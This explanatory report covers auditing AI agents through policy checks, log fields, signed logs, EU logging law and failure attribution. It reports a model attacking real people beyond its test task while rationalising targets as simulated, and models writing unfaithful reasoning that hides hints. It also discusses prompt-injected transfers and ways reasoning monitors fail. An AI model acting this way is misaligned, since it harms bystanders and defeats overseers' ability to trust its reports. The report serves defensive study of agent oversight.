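A check can also crash or time out. Letting the call through, as Reddy and colleagues do, gives an attacker a reason to cause crashes. If p is the chance that an unchecked call is forbidden, H the harm it would then do, and C the cost of blocking a permitted call, blocking is better when

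p × H > (1 − p) × C.

In the airline test, 36.8% of the unprotected agent's changes broke the policy even on the lenient reading of confirmation. At that rate, blocking is better if a forbidden change does more than 1.7 times as much harm as a false block. A wrongly cancelled ticket probably passes that threshold, since a permitted cancellation can usually wait for a human clerk. A flight-status lookup probably doesn't, so the agent could carry on if the check fails.

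## What must an agent's log contain to be checked against rules?

An auditor cannot apply even a correct rule if the agent's log lacks the facts the rule refers to. Kekatos and colleagues measured how often this happens by replaying recorded runs through a monitor for temporal rules. They did not run any agents, so their results show which runs a rule would have flagged, but not how an agent would have responded to being blocked.

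### Five general rules on old runs

Each of the five rules requires approval before one type of risky action: deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. A program sorted the tools into these types by searching their names for words such as "delete" or "transfer".

The main test used AgentDojo's published runs of a GPT-4o agent with no defence. The rules flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 runs where an attack succeeded (70.1%). They also flagged 36 of 123 runs with no planted instructions (29.3%, 95% interval 22.0 to 37.8).

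None of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type, regardless of who had asked for it. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have done the same. In banking, where attacks and legitimate tasks both usually involve moving money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. In travel, the figures were 16.5% and 11.1%. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking actions.

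Both headline figures need some caution. A run counts as detected if any rule fires during it, so the flag may concern a payment the user wanted. In 1,012 of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call. Kekatos and colleagues treat this as early warning, but some of those flags may have been unrelated to the attack.

The false-alarm rate may be overstated. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, for a total of 124. Kekatos and colleagues also had 124 runs, counting 123 harmless ones and one they excluded because it contained no tool calls. The match suggests that 27 of the "harmless" runs gave the agent an attacker's goal as if it were the user's own request. Flagging those runs would arguably be correct.

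Two other collections of recorded runs gave mixed results. STAC contains 483 attacks that build up over several calls, and the rules flagged the harmful last step in 71.8% of them. Stray flags on earlier steps don't count towards this figure, but STAC has no harmless runs for comparison. R-Judge contains 571 records labelled safe or unsafe, and the rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. They missed most of the unsafe records because the harm was mostly in what the agent wrote, such as bad advice, rather than in the type of action it took.

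### Two transfers with the same calls

Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs in which the agent makes the same three calls. It reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the money goes to the account shown in earlier transactions with that supplier. In the other run, the money goes to an account that appears in the text of an email but not in the transaction history.

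A log that recorded only the names of the tools would be identical for both runs. To tell them apart, a checker needs the recipient of the transfer and the recipients in the earlier lookup. The rule then becomes

□ ∀p (transfer(p) → ◆ known(p)),

or in words, every transfer to a recipient p needs an earlier record that shows p as a party to the user's past transactions. The table compares this rule with the general one on the banking runs.

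| Rule | Successful attacks flagged (95% interval) | Harmless runs flagged (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Flag any transfer without an approval | 79.2% (75.7 to 82.3) | 44.0% (26.7 to 62.9) |
| Flag any transfer to an unknown recipient | 70.0% (66.1 to 73.6) | 24.0% (11.5 to 43.4) |

False alarms fell from 11 to 6, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain because there were only 25 harmless runs. The narrower rule cannot raise more false alarms than the general one, because it can fire only where the general one does. GPT-4o also seems to be a favourable case. Its false-alarm rate fell by 20 percentage points, while the median fall across the 22 models with published banking runs and no defence was 8 points, and the largest was 24.

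The narrower rule missed 53 attacks that the general rule flagged. Presumably the money in those runs went to someone already in the account's records, as in the attacks that got past Yu and colleagues' banking rule.

A similar rule for email, which flags messages to anyone outside the user's directory, had a smaller effect. It reduced false alarms in the office tasks from 7 to 5 of 46 runs and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

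A history of past recipients cannot distinguish a new supplier's bill from a fraudulent request, because both lead to an unknown account. The checker also needs a record of whether the user approved the payment.

### Fields that the benchmarks lack

Kekatos and colleagues then counted how many recorded runs contain the information that rules about history need.

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
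|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Recipient of money or data | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Clock times | none | none | none |
| State before and after the action | none | none | none |
| Whether the action can be undone | none | none | none |

All three record the order of calls, which is enough to check "approval must come before deletion" but not "consent expires after 24 hours". To show that their monitor could handle such time limits, Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs. In one, the monitor accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export 48 hours after it. This demonstrates the rule language but provides no evidence about how often real agents break such rules.

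In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe three possible results of checking a log against a rule: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log has too little information to tell. They state as a general proposition that if the rule needs a field that no relevant entry contains, the result is always the third, however many events the log holds. If an airline's log omits booking times, for example, an auditor who has only the log can't apply the 24-hour condition to any cancellation.

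Many monitors can report only that a rule was followed or broken, not that the log is inconclusive. As in Datalog, the rules that Kekatos and colleagues used treat an approval missing from the log as proof that nobody approved. That is true in AgentDojo, but in a company a manager could have approved by telephone. Nian and colleagues suggest that a log may need explicit entries for the start and end of each phase, and they regard the problem as unsolved. Such entries would distinguish a request for approval that nobody answered from an approval process that nobody logged.

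### Approval needs a turn in the conversation

Adding an approval field to AgentDojo's logs would not have helped, because the user never gets a chance to respond to an action the agent proposes. Each of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs that Kekatos and colleagues examined has exactly one user message, the opening request, and none of the benchmark's 68 tools requests approval from anyone. The few "confirmations" in the table can therefore only be phrases in the opening request.

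STAC's users send 2.6 messages per run on average. A strict search found words granting permission in 39 of the 483 runs, but the words came before the harmful step, when an approval could have mattered, in only three.

For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues ran the same search on 1,980 published runs of τ-bench, whose policies require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before making a change. Users averaged 7.1 messages per run. In 1,039 runs (52.5%), the user gave permission before a database change, always in reply to an agent message with no tool call. The rate was between 46% and 65% in both the airline and retail domains and for both models in the recordings.

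This shows that approvals appear in logs when the interaction allows for them, but not that the agents followed the confirmation rule. A change occurs in 88.7% of the runs, and about four in ten of those runs have no recognisable approval before it. Either the agent skipped the question or the search missed the customer's wording. Even when an approval precedes a change, it may concern something else. None of the 26 tools in τ-bench records an approval as a separate event, so a checker has to interpret what the customer wrote.

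τ-bench has no labels for attacks, so Kekatos and colleagues could not measure detection on it. They would like a benchmark that combines its conversations with AgentDojo's attacks. AgentDyn does not fill this gap, because Li and colleagues told its agents to finish without asking for confirmation.

The same limit applies when a company's agent works overnight with nobody available. The agent would have to hold risky actions until morning, or the user would have to permit them in advance, in terms precise enough for code to match to a later action.

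### Twelve fields

Kekatos and colleagues propose that a log record twelve fields for every event. They name the fields without defining each one. Applied to the airline and banking tasks, the fields would let a checker decide questions such as these:

| Field | What a checker could decide |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Was the booking less than 24 hours old when the agent cancelled it? Had the consent expired? |
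| Actor | Did the agent, the customer or a supervisor do this? |
| Tool | Was the agent allowed to use this function? |
| Action | Was this a lookup, a payment or a deletion, whatever the tool's name suggests? |
| Object | Did the agent check the same reservation that it cancelled? |
| Recipient | Did the money go to someone the user had dealt with before? |
| Source | Did the account number come from the user, a lookup or an email? |
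| Approval ID | Which approval covers this action, and has the agent already used it for another? |
| Session ID | Did the approval come from this conversation or an earlier one? |
| State before | Was the ticket eligible for cancellation at that moment? |
| State after | Did the tool change what it was supposed to change and nothing else? |
| Trust domain | Does the source of this fact count as reliable under the policy? |

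The Action field would remove a source of error in the study itself. The original word lists classed a tool that only retrieved past transactions as one that moved money, because its name contained "transaction". Kekatos and colleagues corrected this and similar mistakes, and checked the program's labels against 54 tools they had labelled by hand. The program's main label was right for 47 of them. Using the hand-made labels instead raised detection on AgentDojo from 70.1% to 79.9% and false alarms from 29.3% to 43.9%.

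They argue that the fields are easy to record because the program around the agent has all of them when the agent calls a tool. That seems right for the time, the tool and the session, but is less clear for the state before and after the call, which rented software may not expose. Recording the trust domain also requires someone to decide which sources are reliable.

Kekatos and colleagues want an approval to apply to one exact recipient and amount, but the list has no field for the amount. It also lacks fields for the control layer's verdict and the version of the policy in force. Without the version, an auditor might judge an old cancellation by a rule that the airline introduced later.

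Nian and colleagues add that a log should include failed attempts. They describe an agent that drafts an email, is stopped by a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval for the new version. If the log contains only the email that went out, the auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule. When one agent delegates work to another, the log should also show who started the task. Otherwise the auditor sees only the agent that made the last call.

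### Keeping the record trustworthy

A log contains text from many people, including outsiders whose emails or documents the agent has read. A checker that looks for facts anywhere in the log may treat an outsider's statement as if it came from the company's records. The banking rule had this weakness because it identified known recipients by the layout of text in earlier messages.

Kekatos and colleagues fixed the rule by counting a recipient as known only if the account number appears in the answer to a lookup the agent made. The policy also has to specify which lookups count, since requesting an email doesn't make its text more reliable. On ordinary logs, the two versions of the rule gave the same verdicts, flagging 403 of 576 successful attacks and 6 of 25 harmless runs. On logs with misleading outside text, the original version was often wrong, while the stricter one was right every time.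 Testing only on ordinary logs would therefore have given a company no reason to prefer the stricter rule. Even the stricter rule could give a wrong verdict if the account history contained an error.

Somebody could also alter a log after the event. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a sign. An append-only log does not allow anyone to delete or reorder entries, but the entries contain nothing that would let a reader verify this. A hash-chained log adds a short fingerprint, or hash, to each entry, which the program computes from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

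hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁).

When each log entry's fingerprint depends on the one before it, editing entry 50 invalidates its fingerprint and every later one. But someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all. Signing the log with a secret key prevents this, and an outsider can verify the signatures without relying on the company's system.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a working example of a signed log, kept by a layer that intercepts tool calls in 14 agent frameworks. The layer searches the arguments for suspicious patterns, applies the operator's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. During a hold, the agent stops for up to five minutes while the reviewer sees the tool, the full arguments and the reasons for concern. This provides the turn for approval that AgentDojo lacks, and the layer records the reviewer's decision. It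 signs every record and links it to the previous one.

AEGIS's checks added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls. It wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them database queries that contained an "or" condition. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set, but its designers assembled that set from known techniques, so the result is little evidence of how well it would block unfamiliar ones.

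According to Nian and colleagues, two of whom also built AEGIS, each record contains the tool's name, its arguments and output, the time and the decision. An auditor can tell from these what the agent did and what the layer decided. The auditor would also need the state of the reservation before the call to recheck the airline's cancellation rule, and that is not on the list. The records identify the agent that made a call more reliably than they identify the chain of agents and people behind it.

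A log can have a valid chain and still be incomplete. AEGIS does not record calls that bypass the software it monitors. Someone could also delete the most recent entries, because the shorter chain would still be valid. Regularly sending the latest fingerprint to an outside party would expose the deletion, as well as a company that held the signing key and rewrote its own log.

### What the law requires

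The main legal requirement for logging in the European Union is Article 12 of the AI Act, which covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the product is on the market, and let the organisations that use the system monitor its operation.

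Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A log could probably serve the three general purposes without most of the twelve fields, and the article does not mention approvals or the origin of data.

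The duty does not apply yet. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. An amending regulation postponed these rules in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Some trade articles, including TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk*, still give the old date of 2 August 2026.

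Many agents will fall outside Article 12, although Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) tells developers that their agent is probably high-risk. The classification depends on what the agent is for. Under Annex III, National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists uses including hiring, credit scoring, and the pricing of life and health insurance. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one that cancels airline tickets probably would not.

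Companies that develop or use high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, which sets out the duties of users, other laws may change this period, especially those on personal data. Those laws may apply to a detailed log, because fields such as the recipient and the state of a customer's record often contain personal data.

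Article 12 also doesn't require protection against tampering. A log that someone could have altered unnoticed still has some value as evidence, because an investigator can compare it with bank statements or the customer's own emails. Signing makes the log useful even where no such records exist. A writer in Help Net Security, who is building a tool that signs agent logs, goes too far in arguing that a log without such protection has no value as evidence.

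Technical standards may eventually specify the details. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, while its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was still at the enquiry stage. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* page lists the international standard as under publication. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, the European draft covers how to identify the events worth logging and which events a system's users need for monitoring. Only the European draft is meant to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

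## Do logs let people find out what went wrong and why?

A reader can reach the wrong explanation from a log that contains every field a rule needs. To test whether logs show what went wrong and why, researchers have to ask people or a program to work it out from the logs, then compare the answers with known facts. Kim makes strong claims about auditability in papers on the Structured Cognitive Loop without running this kind of test.

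### What "complete traceability" measures

Kim's November 2025 paper measures auditability in two ways. Audit trail completeness is the percentage of decisions with complete traces, and the evidence citation rate is the percentage of claims backed by stored evidence. Both were 100% in the scripted weather run, in which the program recorded all 13 trace entries.

Kim does not list the 13 entries. The printed trace has 16, one for each of four modules in each of four cycles, and the printed log has five. Whichever entries Kim counted, the result shows that the program recorded what its designer told it to record. This is worth testing because software can lose records, but the test doesn't measure whether the designer chose the right things to record or whether anyone could use them. The citation rate is even weaker evidence, because it counts the final decision as backed by evidence although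 the entries that decision cites don't exist under those names.

For comparison, Kim reports audit trail completeness of 40% for ReAct and 70% for MemGPT, a system with external memory. Like Kim's violation counts for rival agents, these figures come from older publications. The 40% figure is hard to interpret, because the program that runs a ReAct agent's tools can record every call and every result.

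The September paper, whose preliminary version is *Structured Cognition for Behavioral Intelligence in Large Language Model Agents* (Kim, 2025), comes closer to a test. Kim predicts that the loop's traces will make errors easier to locate and explain, but none of the five measures in the experiment tests this. The closest is a count of unsupported statements, which Kim found by comparing what each agent wrote with its memory and tool results. The loop's agent made 1.2 such statements per 100 tool calls, and the other agents made 2.1 to 2.5. This suggests that the loop's agent made fewer things up, but it isn't evidence that its logs are easier to check, since the same check evidently worked on the other agents' runs.

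Kim also reports, without giving counts, that the loop's failures mostly came from poor proposals by the model, while the other agents failed in a wider variety of ways. A narrower range of faults would shorten an auditor's search.

The design allows a better test than counting log entries. It saves a copy of memory in every cycle, along with a signed log of proposals and approvals. An auditor could rerun the Control module's checks on the saved copies and see whether they produce the same verdicts. If they did, the record would be sufficient to reproduce the module's decisions, but Kim doesn't report such a test.

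In the November paper, Kim acknowledges that nobody has studied users. Kim asks whether non-experts would understand why something was rejected, and whether audit trails might produce "explanation theater", meaning explanations that look adequate but give no real insight. Kim recommends studies with clinicians, lawyers and financial analysts.

### What a log can say about one blocked refund

Suppose the customer with the ten-day-old economy ticket asks for her money back, the agent proposes a refund, and a gate rejects it. An invented log entry might look like this:

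```
proposed:    refund $420 on reservation K7Q2
verdict:     reject
rule:        refund eligibility, version 12
facts read:  economy fare; booked 10 days ago; no insurance;
             airline has not cancelled; nothing flown
rationale:   "The airline changed her flight, so she is
             entitled to her money back."
```

The log entry shows exactly what the agent proposed and which rule rejected it, and an auditor can repeat the gate's check on the recorded facts. If the gates stop at the first rejection, the log may omit other rules the call broke. The recorded facts may also be wrong if the booking system's data was wrong.

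The log entry doesn't establish why the model proposed the refund. The rationale given is that the airline had changed the flight, but the entry would look the same under three different explanations. The model may have accepted the customer's claim that the flight had changed. It may have misread a notice about a new departure gate. Or it may have proposed the refund to placate an angry customer and used the flight change as a justification.

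An auditor could investigate by running the model again with one thing changed. If R is a proposed refund, the effect of the customer's claim is

P(R | prompt with the claim) − P(R | prompt without the claim).

An auditor can test whether a claim in the prompt affected the model's decision by rerunning the model with and without it. If the model proposes a refund in nine of ten runs with the claim and one of ten without it, the claim strongly affects the decision. The auditor needs the complete prompt, the model's version and its settings, and the vendor must still offer that version. The test also measures only the causes that the auditor thinks of changing.

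### Does the written reasoning reveal the cause?

Researchers have used the same method to test the reasons models give for their answers. In April 2025, Anthropic gave two models exam questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. According to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers and left out the hint.

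A model can leave a hint out of its explanation without inventing a reason. Exame also describes a July 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The 25% and 39% figures may therefore understate how informative the written reasoning was. Even so, an auditor reading one of those explanations would often not have learned that there was a hint.

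Those models are old, and answering exam questions is unlike running an agent. More recent evidence comes from a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. During a test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly.

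These results count against relying on the rationale in the log, or on the model's later answers, to explain why an agent acted as it did. The logged rationale may be a bad argument that the model would have replaced with another. When questioned afterwards, the model may give sensible reasons that had no influence on what it did. An auditor can still use both as leads if there is another way to check them.

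A plausible rationale can make an audit worse. In a simulated security test that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI doesn't report how many records the comparison included or why the reviewer did worse. In other tests presented at the ICML conference, written reasoning helped reviewers find problems that the actions alone did not reveal. Because reasoning can help or hinder a review, it might be better for an auditor to judge the action against the recorded facts before reading the rationale.

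A rationale's usefulness also depends on the question being asked. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes influence (why a model gave an answer) from process (the steps it took or the topics it considered). CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning. The refund rationale might accurately record that the model compared the fare with the policy but omit the customer's anger. As the title indicates, monitoring can fail even on tasks that the model cannot do without writing down its reasoning.

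### Reasoning that the model does not write down

Language models can make many decisions without writing out any reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

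One of AISI's tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes.

A separate test on a wider range of tasks had a similar result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the task length at which the model succeeds half the time without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the available tasks. The same researchers had earlier expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

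A clerk takes a minute or two to check whether an economy ticket qualifies for a refund. A current model could probably do all the reasoning for that decision, including any weighing of the customer's mood, without writing any of it down. A short rationale therefore doesn't show that the decision involved little reasoning.

Models are likely to get better at reasoning without written steps. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that this ability improves when initial training makes models better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. They caution that the ability is an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor.

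Newer models can also change how they write their reasoning when told to. Financial Express, in *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, reports OpenAI's figures for reasoning of about 1,000 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking complied with such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. The test doesn't show how often models do this unprompted, but it does mean that text planted in a prompt could affect the rationale an auditor reads as well as the action.

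A company's log may not contain the model's original reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives its customers summaries of the reasoning and withholds the full text. Anthropic can return the full text, a summary or nothing, and for some of its models it returns nothing by default. A model has to write each summary, which adds another possible source of error.

### Locating the faulty step

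An auditor who doesn't know why a model made a mistake may still want to find where the trouble began, which researchers call failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error causes the failure. If an agent misreads the fare class at step 4 and pays a refund at step 9, the correct answer is step 4. In a system of several agents, finding the step is harder than finding the agent responsible, because one agent may have acted many times.

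The first widely used benchmarks, Who&When and TRAIL, date from 2025. Who&When contains 184 failed runs by systems of several agents, with the responsible agent and step marked in each. *DeFA* (2026) reports how three language models did when they judged the runs step by step:

| Result | Range across the three models |
|---|---|
| Exact step | 22.3% to 27.2% |
| Within one step | 41.3% to 41.8% |
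| Within three steps | 59.2% to 60.9% |
| Responsible agent | 41.3% to 46.7% |

A tool with these results could save an auditor time. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a run can have dozens or hundreds of steps, and tracing one by hand is expensive and gives inconsistent results. The tool would narrow the search to about seven steps in six runs out of ten, but it would send the auditor to the wrong part of the run in the other four.

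Specialised methods aim to locate faults more accurately. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to turn each step into numbers, and a separate model then scores how unusual each step is, given the steps before and after it. It located faults on Who&When significantly more accurately than methods that ask a language model directly, and at lower cost. Another approach is to train a model for the task. AgenTracer, which *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses as a comparison, is a small open model trained on about 2,500 failures with the faulty step marked. Such labels are expensive, and experts can disagree about which step was decisive.

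Who&When Pro, a much larger successor, avoids that disagreement by using deliberately inserted errors. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's designers took successful runs, inserted an error at a known step, and kept only the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures across 15 agent frameworks. The cause of each failure is certain because the same run succeeded without the error. But inserted errors may be easier to spot than those agents make themselves, so results on this benchmark may not carry over fully to real runs.

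Some errors don't matter because the agent corrects them. *When to Intervene?* (2026) therefore labels 1,259 runs of web browsing and office work with where each error began, where the agent visibly noticed it, and whether the agent recovered. A method that flags the first mistake in a run as the cause of a failure would often pick an error that the agent had already corrected.

Who&When and its successor contain only failed runs, so they don't test whether an auditor can identify which runs need investigating. A silent policy violation, such as a wrongful cancellation, may never be marked as a failure. A rule that checks the recorded call can detect such a violation more reliably than a search for unusual steps can. But the rule would flag the cancellation at step 9, and the auditor would still have to trace the cause back to step 4.

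### What happens when people read the logs

Two studies from 2026 measured what people could work out from records of agents' runs. Both compared ordinary logs with a structured display.

*AgentStepper* (2026) describes a debugger for programming agents. It presents a run as a conversation, with a one-sentence summary of each event and the code changes after each tool call. In a study of twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates, half used the debugger and half read the agents' log files in a code editor. They had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about one run. For each of two runs, they had 12 minutes to find a bug in the program around the model.

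*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a run as a branching diagram. Twenty people with experience of programming agents each answered one multiple-choice question about each of ten recorded runs, five shown as diagrams and five as plain terminal output. Some questions were about what the agent had done, and others were about where or why it had gone wrong.

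| Study and task | Ordinary logs | Structured display |
|---|---|---|
| AgentStepper, questions about one run (median score) | 64% | 67% |
| AgentStepper, bugs found | 2 of 12 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Yan and colleagues, correct answers | 76% | 95% |
| Yan and colleagues, average time per question | 99.7 seconds | 44.0 seconds |

The VibeTrace result is better supported than the other, because every participant used both formats and the differences in accuracy and time are both statistically significant. But the tool's designers wrote the questions, and the questions were multiple-choice, so participants could pick the right answer from a list. People investigating a real failure have to find the answer without one.

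*AgentStepper* reports a significant difference for each of the two bugs, but that claim seems too strong when three of five people found a bug in one group and one of six did in the other. Fisher's exact test, which suits samples this small, gives a p-value of about 0.24, so chance could easily explain the gap. The result is promising but needs a larger study.

In one of the bugs, an agent proposed a repair and the tool returned a success message, but the code did not change. Someone reading the ordinary log would see a successful repair. *AgentStepper* recorded the state of the code after each call, so its users could see that the code had not changed. Summaries and a clearer layout would not have been enough, because the ordinary log did not contain this information.

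Participants had difficulty identifying causes. In one case that Yan and colleagues describe, an agent had to compare two interface designs and produce a web page, but the page never appeared. The diagram marked three errors in red. One was a temporary limit on web searches, which did no harm. The other two, a rejected shell command and an invalid tool call, occurred because nobody had given the agent a tool for writing files. The user found this explanation in a summary at the end of the run. In interviews before the study, developers had said they distrusted summaries that agents write about themselves and preferred records of observable actions.

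### The missing experiment

Both studies changed how people saw a run, but not how the agent worked. Neither compares agents with and without a separate control layer, so neither tests the claim that separating control from reasoning makes an agent easier to audit. An experiment could do so with three versions of one agent:

- The agent runs without a control layer.
- A control layer checks every call and logs its verdict, the rule and the facts, but blocks nothing.
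- The same layer also blocks the calls it rejects.

A layer that only logs doesn't change the agent's behavior. The researchers could therefore show the same runs to different auditors, with and without the layer's entries, and attribute any difference in their answers to those entries. They could then compare the logging version with the blocking version to see whether blocks make runs easier or harder to follow. Blocks might do either, since they stop faults from spreading but add retries to the log.

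The researchers would need to know the true cause of each fault. As in Who&When Pro, they could insert errors at known steps, such as a misread fare class, a false customer claim or a mistake in the rule. They should also include runs with no fault, to measure false alarms, and runs in which a hint changed the agent's proposal but does not appear in its rationale. These last runs would show whether a convincing rationale misleads people as it seems to have misled GPT-6.2 Astra.

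The auditors should be people who handle complaints or compliance, and all should use the same display. For each run, they would say what the agent proposed, whether the policy allowed it, where the first error occurred and what caused it. The researchers should score the four answers separately, because a layer could easily improve the answers about permission without changing those about causes, and an average would not show the difference.

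The study would have to be larger than the existing ones. If auditors answered 76% of questions correctly without the layer's entries, as Yan and colleagues' participants did with plain logs, the researchers would need about 240 answers for each of the three versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 86%. Forty auditors who each judged 18 runs would provide that many, but the study would need somewhat more because answers from the same person are related.
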